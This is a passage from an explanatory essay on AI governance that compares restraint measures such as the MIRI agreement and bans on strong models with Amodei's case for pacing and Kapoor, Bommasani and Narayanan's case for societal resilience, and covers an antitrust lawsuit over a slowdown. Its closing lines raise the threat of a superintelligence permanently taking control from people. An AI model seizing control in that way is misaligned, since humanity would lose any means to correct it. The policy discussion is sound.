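| Ban on publishing strong models | Weights | Cooperation of every capable country | One release or theft |
| Appeals to leave | People | Continued persuasion and other jobs | New staff or AI agents take over |
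| Manchester Compact | None directly | Regular reports and diplomacy | Governments sign but change little |

### Objections to restraint

Permanent policing would give governments a lot of power. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors could examine training code and data, and governments would keep track of researchers' jobs. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes an extreme version of this control, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone preparing a catastrophe. Bostrom was exploring what a world with very dangerous, easily available technology might need, and he warned about the risks of such a system.

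Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so as a defence of controls that last for decades, because a later government might keep them for other purposes after the original danger had passed.

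Restraint would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The MIRI agreement would allow existing models and specialised medical AI, which would preserve some benefits but not those that depend on stronger general-purpose models. The losses may be small if the delay lasts six weeks, but could be enormous if it lasts several decades. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify such losses. Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small without stopping, and that a pause might let authoritarian states get ahead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe.

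Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

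A legal limit would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than bargaining with each other. It would also address Karpf's question in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) about whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

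Resilience has a practical advantage over restraint because it doesn't depend on keeping any ingredient of frontier AI scarce. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a stolen model, a public one or no AI at all. Resilience needs upkeep, such as new software and trained staff, but each country can provide this for itself.

Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt that they would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get the new tools first. This argument is convincing for some kinds of misuse, and it is why a short delay can help resilience. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their cryptography findings while people replace the weak encryption. But this approach works only if there is a known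 repair and enough time to make it. If a superintelligence could permanently take control from people, there might be no chance to repair the damage. Scher and colleagues designed their whole agreement to prevent such a system, whereas Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that one is coming.
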